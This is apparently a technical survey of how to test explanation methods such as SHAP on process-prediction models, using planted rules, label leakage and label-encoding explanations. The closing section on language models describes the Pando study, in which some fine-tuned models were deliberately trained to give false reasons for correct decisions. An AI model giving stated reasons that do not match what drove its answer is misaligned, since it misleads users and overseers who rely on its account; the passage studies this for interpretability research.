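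The documents now get a score of 0.08 because their status is unrecorded, which makes the model rely on the call. The score is the same whether the documents later turn out to be missing or complete. This is consistent with the limit described above, but a reader could easily mistake the score for evidence that documents are missing.

A planted-rule experiment by Rizzi and colleagues shows another way a later event can affect an explanation. They used 4,800 simulated insurance claims and altered the training labels so that a claim was positive only if acceptance was its fifth event. In the test data, every accepted claim was positive, so the model made mistakes on claims accepted at other points. Rizzi and colleagues used SHAP to find patterns in these mistakes.

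The model saw only the first four events, so it could not use the fifth. All three leading patterns contained an acceptance at event 4, which is evidence about event 5 because a claim accepted at event 4 is unlikely to be accepted again at event 5. The explanation correctly identified the available evidence about the planted condition, but it would have failed under a score based on whether it included event 5.

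In another version, the researchers planted an error about customer type, which is known from the start of the sequence. The correct rule covered gold customers under 60, but the altered training labels also included silver customers. All three leading patterns in the model's mistakes contained "silver".

### Dividing credit over a long sequence

Calculating SHAP values for every event in a long sequence takes a lot of computation. *TimeSHAP* (2020), which adapts SHAP to recurrent models, reduces the work by combining older events into one group when their joint importance is small. This loses detail about the individual events in that group.

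A small joint score can hide two large effects that cancel. Suppose the call agreed with the documents in 75% of cases instead of 90%. For a high amount without a call, the best prediction at event 3 would be 0.25, the same as the average. The amount would have a score of about 0.19 and the absence of a call about −0.19, so an explainer that combined events 1 and 2 would give them a joint score of zero.

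In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) tested how well SHAP divides credit over time in models that predict patients' survival. They simulated 2,000 patients with a slowly changing biomarker, a treatment that began at a particular time, a fixed risk factor and an irrelevant feature. Each feature at each time step counted as a separate input. They calculated the reference values with conditional SHAP, using the distributions they had used to generate the data.

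On a model called DySurv, Anokhina and colleagues' conditional estimator had half the error of a marginal one (0.0032 compared with 0.0064). On Dynamic-DeepHit, it had twice the marginal estimator's error (0.0273 compared with 0.0135), and did about as badly as random noise. The second result is surprising because the conditional reference should favour a conditional estimator. They suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit had not learned the correlations over time, but they did not test this.

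On real records of patients with a liver disease, the marginal version attributed nearly all of Dynamic-DeepHit's output to the latest time step, while the conditional version attributed more to earlier steps. Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal sampling can exaggerate the importance of the latest step. But Dynamic-DeepHit also feeds the last measurement directly into its final layers, so the marginal result may accurately reflect how the model works. The correct attributions for these records are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which version is right.

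### Explaining segments of a loan process

*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, July 2026) divides each trace into segments and calculates a SHAP value for each one. A score for a single event can be hard to interpret without its context, while a score for the whole trace does not show which part mattered.

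The segmentation algorithm looks for places to cut a trace where the transition between activities is rare in the log. Each segment's score is the sum of −log *p* over its transitions, where *p* is the probability that the second activity directly follows the first. Cutting at a rare transition removes its large term from the sum, but every cut adds a penalty. The algorithm chooses the cuts that give the lowest total. KernelSHAP then hides and reveals whole segments, replacing each hidden event with a typical event made from the most common categories and average numeric values.

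To test the segmentation, they selected cases with known change points from the SimBank loan simulator. Cancelled cases had one change point, when the bank skipped contact with headquarters. Accepted cases had two, when the bank contacted headquarters and when it calculated an offer. The F1 scores for finding these points were 0.885 for cancelled cases and 0.874 for accepted ones.

These scores measure whether segments begin in the right places, not whether the SHAP values match the planted rule. The segments depend only on the order of activities in the log, so they would be the same for a model that predicted at random. A tester could use the same simulated cases to test the SHAP values by explaining prefixes that end just before and just after the bank skips headquarters. Attribution should shift to the segment containing that activity.

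The expected values for such a test would have to use the same replacement event. In the loan example, if the typical event has a low amount and no call, the correct values at event 2 for a high amount with a call are 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.35 and 0.30.

Sahatova and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the first 30 events of each sequence in two real logs, one of loan applications and one of building permits. They chose this length because shorter prefixes often lacked enough context for accurate predictions, and longer ones were more likely to contain events that revealed the outcome and would dominate the explanation.

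They had no known explanations for these logs, so they replaced parts of each prefix and measured the relative change in the prediction. On the loan log, replacing the segments rated most important, which covered 40% of the prefix, changed predictions of cancellation by 77% on average. Replacing the rest changed them by less than 1%. Explanations of individual events did slightly better, with a change of 83% when the most important parts were replaced. Both kinds of explanation therefore identified parts of the sequence that influenced the model.

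The explanations linked repeated loan offers to cancellation. The model wrongly predicted cancellation for some accepted applications that already had several offers in the first 30 events. Sahatova and colleagues suggest that the cut-off contributed to such errors because the decisive events may have come later. This is plausible, but distinguishing this cause from poor training would require data with a known deciding event.

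### SHAP values plotted by prefix length

A natural way to follow a case is to plot each feature's SHAP value against the prefix length. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable predictive process monitoring*, studied how people read such plots. In one of their examples, the score for the fourth event stays positive from length 4 onwards, while the score for the second event repeatedly changes sign. They suggest that the plot can increase users' confidence in explanations based on a stable feature.

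However, st, able scores are a poor sign that a method is correct. In the refused loan application with a call, the correct score for the call is 0.30 at lengths 2 and 3 and zero at length 4. A method that kept crediting the call at length 4 would give steadier scores but would be wrong about the model. Across all applications, the mean absolute score for the amount is 0.25 at every length, although its score in an individual application changes. The call's average falls from 0.20 to zero at event 4, when the documents' average becomes 0.25.

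The lines can also move because the analyst has trained a different model for each prefix length. Velmurugan and colleagues' approach requires 40 classifiers to cover prefixes of 1 to 40 events. A recurrent network that predicts after every step avoids the need for separate models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to such a network, explaining each prediction from the steps up to that point.

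The eight participants in the study by Rizzi and colleagues, four of whom specialised in process prediction, rated this plot the hardest to use of the three they saw. Two of the specialists struggled to understand that each value applied to only one prefix length. Some participants thought at first that "stable" meant a flat line, though a flat line at zero indicates an irrelevant feature.

The specialists were also more reluctant to recommend actions, because the plots showed correlations rather than causes. In the loan example, a call raises the predicted probability of refusal for a high amount from 0.5 to 0.9, but the bank would refuse the same applications if it stopped making calls.

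### When one cause forestalls another

Sequences are also harder to explain when more than one event could have caused the outcome. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, give the example of a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. The transfusion would also have caused a fatal rise in potassium, but the reaction killed the patient first. This is preemption, in which one sufficient cause takes effect before another can. They distinguish it from over-determination, in which two sufficient causes act at the same time, such as a head injury and a ruptured aorta in a road accident.

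Suppose the bank adds a fraud check after the document check, and an alert immediately closes the application as refused. One application has a high amount, missing documents and an alert. The alert caused the refusal, but the bank would have refused the application without it. An explanation method that changes only the alert would attribute no effect to it.

Shapley values do give the alert credit: 2/3, against 1/6 each for the amount and documents, when the baseline is an application with none of these problems. The alert gets more because it is sufficient on its own. If the inputs show only which problems are present, the values would be the same even if the ordinary refusal had come first and the bank had recorded the alert afterwards.

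The theory of actual causality handles preemption by letting an event count as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while selected other facts stay as they actually were. Here, the ordinary refusal never took place. If that fact is held fixed and the alert is removed, there would be no refusal at all, so the alert is a cause.

Yaacov and colleagues built a tool called AC4PM (Actual Causality for Process Monitoring) based on this theory. It takes traces from the training data and a simulator, then looks for those whose prediction differs from that of the case being explained. For each one, it finds the shortest prefix that guarantees the different prediction, judging by the available traces. The events that differ within that prefix are a candidate cause. The tool rejects the candidate if changing only some of those events also changes the prediction in another trace. Each event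 in a remaining set of size *s* gets a score of 1/(1 + *s*), and an event in several sets keeps its highest score.

To the extent that the simulator is accurate, this procedure uses only traces that the process could produce, so it avoids the impossible inputs that marginal SHAP can create.

Under this restriction, the tool does not hold other facts fixed when it changes an event, because, as Yaacov and colleagues explain, doing so could create impossible traces. But holding other facts fixed is the step that identifies the alert as the cause in the fraud example. A possible trace leads to a granted application only if the alert changes along with either the amount or the documents. With a complete set of traces and a model that follows the bank's rule, the tool would give the alert, the amount and the documents a score of 1/3 each and would not show that the alert preempted the ordinary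 refusal.

Yaacov and colleagues tested AC4PM on 22 datasets from real logs, which had no planted rule. They compared it with LIME and KernelSHAP on stability between runs, running time and explanation size. AC4PM was usually the most stable method when explaining a neural network, and it often gave the shortest explanations. On one loan dataset, its stability score was 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for LIME, but it took 84 seconds per explanation, compared with 2 for LIME. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on many of the datasets.

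Short explanations are not necessarily accurate. In this test, an explanation had to contain enough events that every case sharing them received the same prediction. One building-permit dataset has 577 cases with 576 different sequences, and AC4PM's explanations for the neural network contained about 6% of the events, or two to three in a sequence of average length. Those few events may appear together in only one case, and an explanation that matches only one case meets the requirement automatically.

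The loan data would allow a more direct test. The amount, channel, call and documents have only 16 combinations, so the tester can supply every possible trace, with each value recorded as a separate event. At length 4, a refused application should have scores of 1/2 each for the amount and the documents, and zero for the channel and the call. At length 3, a high amount with a call should have scores of 1/2 each for the amount and the call.

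### A prefix sweep

A prefix sweep repeats the planted-rule test at each prefix length to check that credit moves when the deciding event arrives. For the loan data, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Work out the best possible output and the expected attributions for each length before training. The highest achievable accuracy is 75% at length 1, 95% at lengths 2 and 3, and 100% at length 4. A model that clearly exceeds these limits on a large test set must have access to information about the outcome that it should not have.
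2. Cut the same training and test cases at each length, so that differences in the results do not come from using different applications.
3. Train separate models for each length with several seeds, and also train one recurrent model for all lengths. Compare their outputs with the best possible outputs for each combination of recorded values.
4. Explain each prefix using background data of the same length. If the software repeats the amount in every event, hide or reveal all the copies together. Otherwise, the explainer may divide the amount's credit among them.
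5. Compare each explanation with the expected attribution for its length. Report recovery of the planted rule separately, since it should be incomplete before event 4.
6. Explain pairs of applications that differ only in whether documents are missing. Their explanations should be identical up to length 3, apart from any randomness in the method, and should differ at length 4.
7. Repeat the test with several uninformative events between the document check and the decision. The documents' score for a refusal should remain 0.375 as the prefix grows.

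The last step is needed because the document check is the latest event in a four-event prefix. A method that always credited the latest event would pass the test at that length but fail once other events followed.

Comparing the scores at lengths 2 and 3 provides a control. Event 3 adds no information, so any change in the scores between these lengths must come from training, sampling or the way the encoding handles older events. The tester can use the size of this change to judge whether the shift at event 4 is larger than the noise.

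If the call still gets credit at length 4, the tester should first change only the call and check the model's output. If the output changes, the model still uses the call and the credit may be faithful. If the output stays the same, a score near 0.133 for a refused application with a call suggests the software is computing conditional SHAP values. Any other clearly non-zero score points to an error in the explanation method or its settings.

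## When the data give away the answer

If a model that predicts refusals from three-event prefixes clearly exceeds the 95% limit on a large test set, the data contain a leak. A leak is information that would be unavailable in real use, either about the label in the inputs or about test cases in the training data. The phone call (E) is outside the planted rule but isn't a leak, because the bank knows about it before deciding.

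Leakage is common. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan documented it in 294 papers across 17 fields. An explanation can also leak the label, even when the data and the model are sound.

| Where the leak is | Loan example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| An input reveals the label | The inputs include the refusal letter (L) | The explanation credits something that happens after the decision, and accuracy may exceed the possible maximum |
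| Test cases match training cases | One prefix of an application is in the test set and another is in the training set | Accuracy falls when the tester splits the data by case or by time |
| The explanation depends on the label | The explainer shows different features for refusals and grants | The features shown seem to predict the label better than all the inputs together |

### An input that reveals the label

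The bank sends a refusal letter after every refusal and never after a grant. Suppose a model receives the amount (H), the documents (D) and the letter (L), and predicts refusal (1) whenever there is a letter. It is 100% accurate. With no inputs revealed, its expected output is 1/4. For a refused application, revealing the letter raises this to 1, and revealing H or D changes nothing. The marginal SHAP values are therefore 3/4 for L and 0 for H and D.

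This explanation is faithful to the model, but it recovers none of the planted rule. A tester who looked only at recovery would blame SHAP, although the fault is in the data. The model would also be useless in practice. The bank sends letters only after it decides, so the model would grant every application.

Accuracy does not expose this leak, because a model that used H and D would also score 100%. Conditional SHAP also cannot show whether the model uses the letter. For a refusal, it gives 5/12 to the letter and 1/6 each to the amount and the documents. It gives the same values for a model that follows the planted rule and ignores the letter, because the two models agree on every real application.

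In 2019, Sindhgatta and colleagues found a leak of this kind in a log of building-permit applications to a Dutch municipality. The labels came from *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring*, which counts a case as positive if the municipality retrieved missing data after sending a confirmation receipt. Sindhgatta's team trained accurate XGBoost models on this log and ranked the features by XGBoost's own importance measure.

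One of the important features was the retrieval of missing data, the event that the model was supposed to predict. Two others were activities closely tied to it. One followed the retrieval in 68% of cases, and the other happened at the same time in 50%. A separate model for ten-event prefixes also relied on the activity that often followed the retrieval.

Sindhgatta and colleagues recognised the leak because they knew the labelling rule and checked the order of events. The ranking alone did not identify it, since the log uses codes such as "08_AWB45_020_2", which mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the process. For a hospital log in the same study, the preprocessing cut each trace just before the event that determined the label, so that event and everything after it stayed out of the inputs.

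Velioglu, Göpfert and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Improved Modeling of Processes*, found events that revealed the label in three of five logs. In a log of COVID-19 patients, for example, the model had to predict whether a patient died, and the trace included the event "Discharge dead". The researchers removed these events and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

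In a log of traffic fines, a case was positive if it ended with a payment. Removing that last event lowered the test AUC of a logistic regression on pairs of consecutive events from 1.00 to 0.46, no better than guessing. For a loan log, the AUC of the same type of model fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. The rest of the loan trace therefore contained nearly all the information needed to predict the label, but some of this may have been leakage. The label depended on whether the bank marked an application as incomplete, and the most important remaining feature was a validation step, which a bank might repeat after finding an application incomplete.

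The encoding affects how easily a model can use a leak. Payments occurred in both classes of traffic fines, and only a payment at the end of the trace revealed the label. A logistic regression given only which events occurred had an AUC of 0.93. When the encoding used pairs of events, "payment, then end of trace" became a feature, and the AUC rose to 1.00.

### Test cases that the model has already seen

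Cutting cases into prefixes before splitting the data can put parts of the same case in both the training and test sets. Suppose a tester cuts each loan application into four prefixes and randomly assigns 80% of all prefixes to the training set. For each prefix in the test set, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that the training set contains at least one other prefix from the same application.

If the inputs include a nearly unique value, such as the exact amount in euros, a flexible model can use it to identify the application and repeat its outcome. The model's accuracy on one-event prefixes could then exceed the 75% maximum, and a faithful explanation would attribute its predictions to the exact amount. *Protocol before progress* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting ships' paths, where overlapping windows from one voyage can end up on both sides of a split.

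Different cases can also have the same sequence of activities. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) examined five logs that researchers often use to test predictions of the next activity. More than 80% of test prefixes had the same activities in the same order as a training prefix, and in two logs the figure was close to 100%. This was true whether they split the cases at random or by time.

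Abb and colleagues then built a baseline that predicts the most common next activity after an identical prefix in the training data, or after the latest activity alone if there is no identical prefix. The baseline matched a neural network on two of the five logs and came within a few percentage points on the other three. Explanation methods are usually tested on such logs too. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) reports that 45 of 67 publications used logs from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, the source of three of the five logs.

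Accuracy on repeated cases is a fair forecast of how the model will perform if future cases are just as repetitive. But it does not show whether the model learned a rule or memorised examples, and a planted-rule test requires knowing which.

Velioglu and colleagues tried to separate the two. In a hospital-billing log, one class had 41,343 traces, of which only 306 were distinct, and the other had 58,653, of which 884 were distinct. They divided the distinct traces between training and test data, and kept only one copy of each in the test set. A decision tree using sequences of three events had an AUC of 0.93 on the training data and 0.49 on the test data. Part of this drop may occur because removing duplicates gives rare traces as much weight as common ones.

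van Rooijen (2025), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Model Evaluations in Predictive Process Monitoring*, tested three published models on datasets corrected for selection bias. Their scores fell well below the published ones, and none predicted the remaining time of a case better than a simple median. Some did well only on cases whose activity sequence was already in the training data.

Simulators often produce few distinct traces. The loan generator is an extreme example, since H, C, E and D have only 16 combinations and a training set of 10,000 will contain them all. A lookup table would be perfectly accurate and equivalent to the planted rule. Memorisation becomes a problem when the simulator produces only a few of many possible inputs. If it generates 50 distinct traces out of thousands of possible ones, a model that has memorised them will still score 100% on the test set. Marginal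 SHAP will then run the model on combinations absent from the training data, and an explanation that is faithful to the model may look nothing like the rule.

The effect of leakage on accuracy depends on the type of model. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test cases into the training data for eight datasets. This raised the AUC by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The increase was 2.6 points for random forests, which can isolate individual cases, but only 0.7 for logistic regression.

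Near-copies can have a similar effect. The oversampling method SMOTE balances rare outcomes by creating artificial cases that lie between real ones. If the analyst applies it before splitting the data into training and test sets, an artificial case in one set can be almost identical to a real case in the other. Grouping test cases by their similarity to the nearest training case can expose the problem. In a test on sequence data, *Refnd* (2026) reports that a neural network's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the true values for test sequences at least 80% identical to a training sequence, but at only 0.50 for those no more than 50% identical to any training sequence.

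Cases with the same origin can also tend to have the same outcome. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict when programmers will remove lines of code. The researchers measured concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order. It was 0.83 when they split the lines into training and test sets by file, about 0.75 when they split them by commit (the batch of changes that added them), and 0.72 when they tested the model on a later period. Programmers often remove lines from the same commit together, and splitting by file puts some of those lines in each set.

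### Explanations that encode the label

An explainer can leak the label through which features it shows. For example, a three-event prefix with a high amount and no call has a 0.1 probability of refusal. As calculated earlier, the SHAP values for refusal are 0.15 for the amount and −0.30 for the absence of a call. The signs are reversed for a grant.

Suppose the tester gives the explainer the actual outcome and shows only the feature that supports it most. The explanation is then "high amount" if the bank refused the application and "no call" if the bank granted it. Anyone who knows the procedure can work out the outcome from the feature shown, even though the inputs alone leave it uncertain.

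This can inflate scores that measure how well the displayed features predict the label. A high amount alone gives a 50% probability of refusal, and the absence of a call gives a 95% probability of a grant. For these applications, the average log probability given to the actual outcome is −0.12 with the one displayed feature and −0.33 with both features. Values closer to zero are better, so the displayed feature seems more informative alone than with the other feature added.

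Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a method's attributions can leak the answer when they depend on the class being explained, as those of SHAP and LIME do. The proof doesn't show that every such method does this. In their hypothetical example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The discharge note says that the patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" makes the chance appear to be 80%. They also tested seven such methods on heart signals, retinal images and discharge notes. When given the true label, many of the methods produced feature subsets that scored better than the full input. They found that errors in the scoring model could explain only part of this improvement.

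Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one prevents this leak on average. In the loan example, the model predicts a grant, so the explanation is always "no call". But that explanation still overstates the prediction, because a grant is 95% likely given only that there was no call, and 90% likely when the amount is included.

Jethani and colleagues propose choosing features that keep the predicted probabilities close to those from the full input. On average, these methods scored better than the others on two of the three datasets. Explaining the same class in every case also removes the explanation's dependence on the outcome. In a small planted-rule test, for example, the tester can always explain the probability of refusal and report every feature.

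Even when the label is withheld, an explainer's choice of features can give it away. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) used a rule with a switch. The label matches feature *a* in 90% of cases when the switch is on, and feature *b* in 90% of cases when it is off. Suppose an explanation shows only *a* or only *b*, whichever applies, and leaves out the switch. If it shows that *a* is 1, this value alone gives a 70% probability that the label is 1. But the explainer chooses *a* only when the switch is on, so its choice raises the probability to 90%.

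Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. They found that REAL-X, one of the methods that Jethani and colleagues classify as keeping the predicted probabilities close to the originals, produces such explanations. When limited to one feature, REAL-X left out the switch in at least 80% of simulated cases. It did so every time in an image version of the test. When they asked the language model Llama 3 to list every word behind its judgement of a film review, it usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film.

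The idea goes back at least to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which showed that a model trained to select features can signal the class through which single feature it selects, whatever that feature's value. Common metrics can miss this. Puli and colleagues prove that two of them, ROAR and FRESH, give a perfect score to the explanation that hides the switch. A third, EVAL-X, predicts the label from the displayed values alone but still ranks this explanation above one that always shows the same feature. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that also scored well on EVAL-X, though they used nothing from the model except its predicted labels. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for information conveyed by the choice of features. Estimating the penalty requires training more models, whose errors can distort the score.

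### Planting a leak on purpose

A tester can check whether an explanation method reveals a leak by planting one and varying its strength. In the loan data, the tester withholds D from the model, since a model that has H and D doesn't need the letter. The remaining inputs are H and L, and the letter matches the label in a chosen share of cases. The table gives the highest possible accuracy and the correct marginal SHAP values for a refused application with a letter, assuming the model outputs the true probability of refusal.

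| Letter matches label | Best accuracy | Value for L | Value for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 87.5% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The letter outranks the amount only when it matches the label in more than about 81% of cases. At 75%, the leak adds 12.5 percentage points to accuracy but still ranks second, so the tester should compare the size of the attribution with the expected value instead of checking which feature ranks first. At 100%, a model can ignore the amount completely, in which case the value for L jumps to 0.75.

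The 50% row is a control. The letter carries no information there, so any importance an explanation assigns to it is a false positive. A second control puts D back in the inputs and keeps the letter's match below 100%. The best model then ignores the letter, so the data contain a leak that this model doesn't use. In every version, the tester should change only the letter and check whether the trained model's output changes.

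Sharma's benchmark includes another graded leak, based on target encoding, which replaces each category with the average label of its cases. For example, an employee's name might be replaced with that employee's refusal rate. If the analyst calculates the averages before splitting the data, each test case's own label contributes to its input. Sharma used random categories unrelated to the label. The leak raised the AUC of a logistic regression by 5.9 percentage points when there were about two cases per category, 2.9 points with five and 0.6 points with fifty. An explanation that credits these categories can be faithful to the model, but it can't be describing a real pattern.

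### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An explanation method may reveal a planted leak to the tester who planted it without helping anyone else find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on this signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They kept models that switched to the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time, and used models that switched less than 10% of the time for comparison.

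Four attribution methods generally highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it, but none reliably revealed the blur. The methods also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not use it, so highlighting alone was poor evidence of a shortcut.

To simulate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of untagged images from the two kinds of model. They reported that the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown shortcut. Their similarity scores support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods they were only 0.32 to 0.42, which by the paper's own rule of thumb means that the explanations looked quite different. But a user normally has no clean model for comparison, and an explanation cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

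They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for models with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations made these people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with a method that tests for concepts the user chooses, such as the tag.

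Leaks may be easier to notice in tables, because a table has a named column for the letter even when no letter exists. If a model uses only that column, the column has a SHAP value of −1/4 in every granted application. But the column's name helps only if the reader knows what it means, as the building-permit codes show.

### Checks before trusting a result

The following checks can find most of these leaks, but each has gaps:

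1. **List when each input becomes known.** Exclude anything recorded after the moment of prediction, such as the letter. Treat events with the same timestamp as the outcome as suspect, and check columns without timestamps, because a system may have filled them in later.
2. **Test each column for giveaways.** *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit-default data, automatically checks whether a numeric column has an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05. It also checks whether row order, row identifiers or missing values reveal the label. Its audit accepted 19 datasets and rejected seven. These checks suit synthetic data too, since a generator that writes all the refusals first will make the row number a leak. But the AUC of the planted letter equals its rate of agreement with the label, so a 90% leak would pass.
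3. **Split whole cases before doing anything else.** Keep all the prefixes of a case together, and use only the training data to balance classes, select features or calculate category averages. In Sharma's benchmark, selecting features with all the labels before splitting added 1.9 percentage points to the AUC.
4. **Split by time as well.** *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) sets the cutoff at 80% of the log's duration, trains on cases that finished earlier and puts cases still running at the cutoff in the test set. This prevents training on future outcomes, but it removes slow cases that started shortly before the cutoff from the training data.
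5. **Count duplicates.** Splitting by time does not remove them, as Abb and colleagues found. Report accuracy separately for test cases with and without an identical training case, and make sure the simulator produces enough of the second kind.
6. **Retrain without the suspect feature.** Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features from their heart-attack data, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. The AUC of all ten models fell by about 0.05, from around 0.89 to 0.84.

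The tester has to use a feature's timing to decide whether it was a leak, because removing any useful feature can lower accuracy after retraining. Accuracy can also stay the same when the removed feature was a leak. In the loan data, a model with H and D is still 100% accurate after the tester removes the letter, but the SHAP values for a refusal change from 3/4 for the letter to 3/8 each for the amount and the documents.

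## Planting rules in language models

The models so far received a fixed set of columns or events. A language model receives the loan application as text, such as "The applicant wants a large loan, applied online and has not sent the documents", and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to refuse it. The tester can plant the rule by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on applications and decisions) or by stating the rule in the prompt. Attribution methods then assign importance to words or to named fields within the text.

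A language model can also give a reason for its answer, which many users would rather read than a row of SHAP values. But the reason is also generated text, and it may not match what determined the decision. A model that refuses applications with a high amount (H) and missing documents (D) could still write "because the applicant applied online". The tester therefore has to treat the stated reason as another explanation that may be wrong.

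### Decision trees in 720 models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google, to follow randomly chosen decision trees. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numeric. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* of these fields, and every path through it tests all *d*. A tree of depth 1 might be "buy the car if it is used", and the bank's rule could be a tree of depth 2.

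Each model was trained on 100,000 examples, written with about 1,000 sentence templates so that it could not rely on one wording. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that were more than 95% accurate in a format absent from the training data, and tested explanations only on inputs for which the model's decision was correct.

A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reason. The rest learned to give the right decision with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the first. In the loan example, the second tree might use the channel (C) and the phone call (E). The model would then refuse an application "because the applicant applied online and there was a call". If the same person applied at a branch and received no call, the model would still refuse, but would cite the branch and the absence of a call.

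A tester who could send both applications would soon notice opposite facts being given as reasons for the same decision. *Pando* does not allow this check, because the person investigating the model receives ten random inputs and cannot choose others.

### What the tools added to ten examples

The investigator in *Pando* is another language model, GPT-5.1. It receives the ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's decisions and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 further inputs, and accuracy is the share of the fine-tuned model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. A separate F1 score compares the fields named in the rule with the fields that affect the fine-tuned model's decisions. Zhong and colleagues identified those fields by repeatedly changing one field while holding the others fixed, and counted it if the output changed more than 1% of the time.

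In the basic version, the investigator gets only the ten examples. In the others, it also gets one kind of extra information about them, such as the model's stated reason. Zhong and colleagues obtained this reason by starting the answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

The other kinds require access to the network's internals. The gradient method measures how much a tiny change in each word's internal representation would shift the model between "yes" and "no", and adds up the results for each field. RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified version of this calculation. The logit lens converts the internal state at each layer into the words that state would predict, and a related method lists the words whose representations are most similar to the state. Sparse autoencoders break the state into features with labels such as "car brands", and circuit tracing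 maps how such features influence one another and the output.

The table gives averages over the four depths, in percent. The last row gives the results of a program that generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest.

| Extra information | Accuracy: no reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Field F1: no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
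|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Word similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
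| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Tree search, no internals | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

When models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any of the internal tools. False reasons reduced accuracy by only about two points, probably because the investigator could check them against the ten examples, but they reduced the field F1 by eight. Models not trained to give reasons mostly gave none or made one up, and asking them helped only slightly.

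Of the internal tools, only RelP and the gradient method clearly improved on the examples alone. Part of their advantage in accuracy is available without looking inside the model. The tree search matched RelP to within 0.2 points when the reasons were false, so GPT-5.1 was not getting everything it could from the ten examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the search only considers trees, and an investigator of a real model would not know that the rule is a tree. But RelP beat the search by 5 to 10 points at identifying the right fields, which is better evidence that it provides information beyond the inputs and outputs.

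The benefit depends on how difficult the rule is. For models that gave no reasons, the ten examples alone produced 94.4% accuracy at depth 1, which left little room for improvement. At depth 4, every internal tool scored between about 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. RelP was still much better than the examples alone at naming the fields, with an F1 of 56.7% compared with 34.0%. This didn't help predictions much because a tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, each with its own threshold or value. RelP's advantage in accuracy was largest, at about 10 points, when the investigator had only three examples.

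Zhong and colleagues also prove that, for an investigator who makes the best possible use of the information, a tool can raise accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the decision on a new input, beyond what the examples, the stated reason and the input itself provide. If the loan model truthfully states its whole rule, the investigator can already predict every decision, so *I* is zero and no tool can help. A tool that shows no measured gain may still provide useful information that GPT-5.1 fails to use.

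### Why gradients helped

To assess the tools separately from the investigator, Zhong and colleagues analysed the tools' scores directly for 80 of the car models. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19.0% in the gradient method's scores and only 2.3% in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule. The sparse autoencoders had a similar problem, since features for car brands were active whether or not the brand affected the decision. Similarly, finding that a loan model represents the missing documents internally does not show that they influence its refusals.

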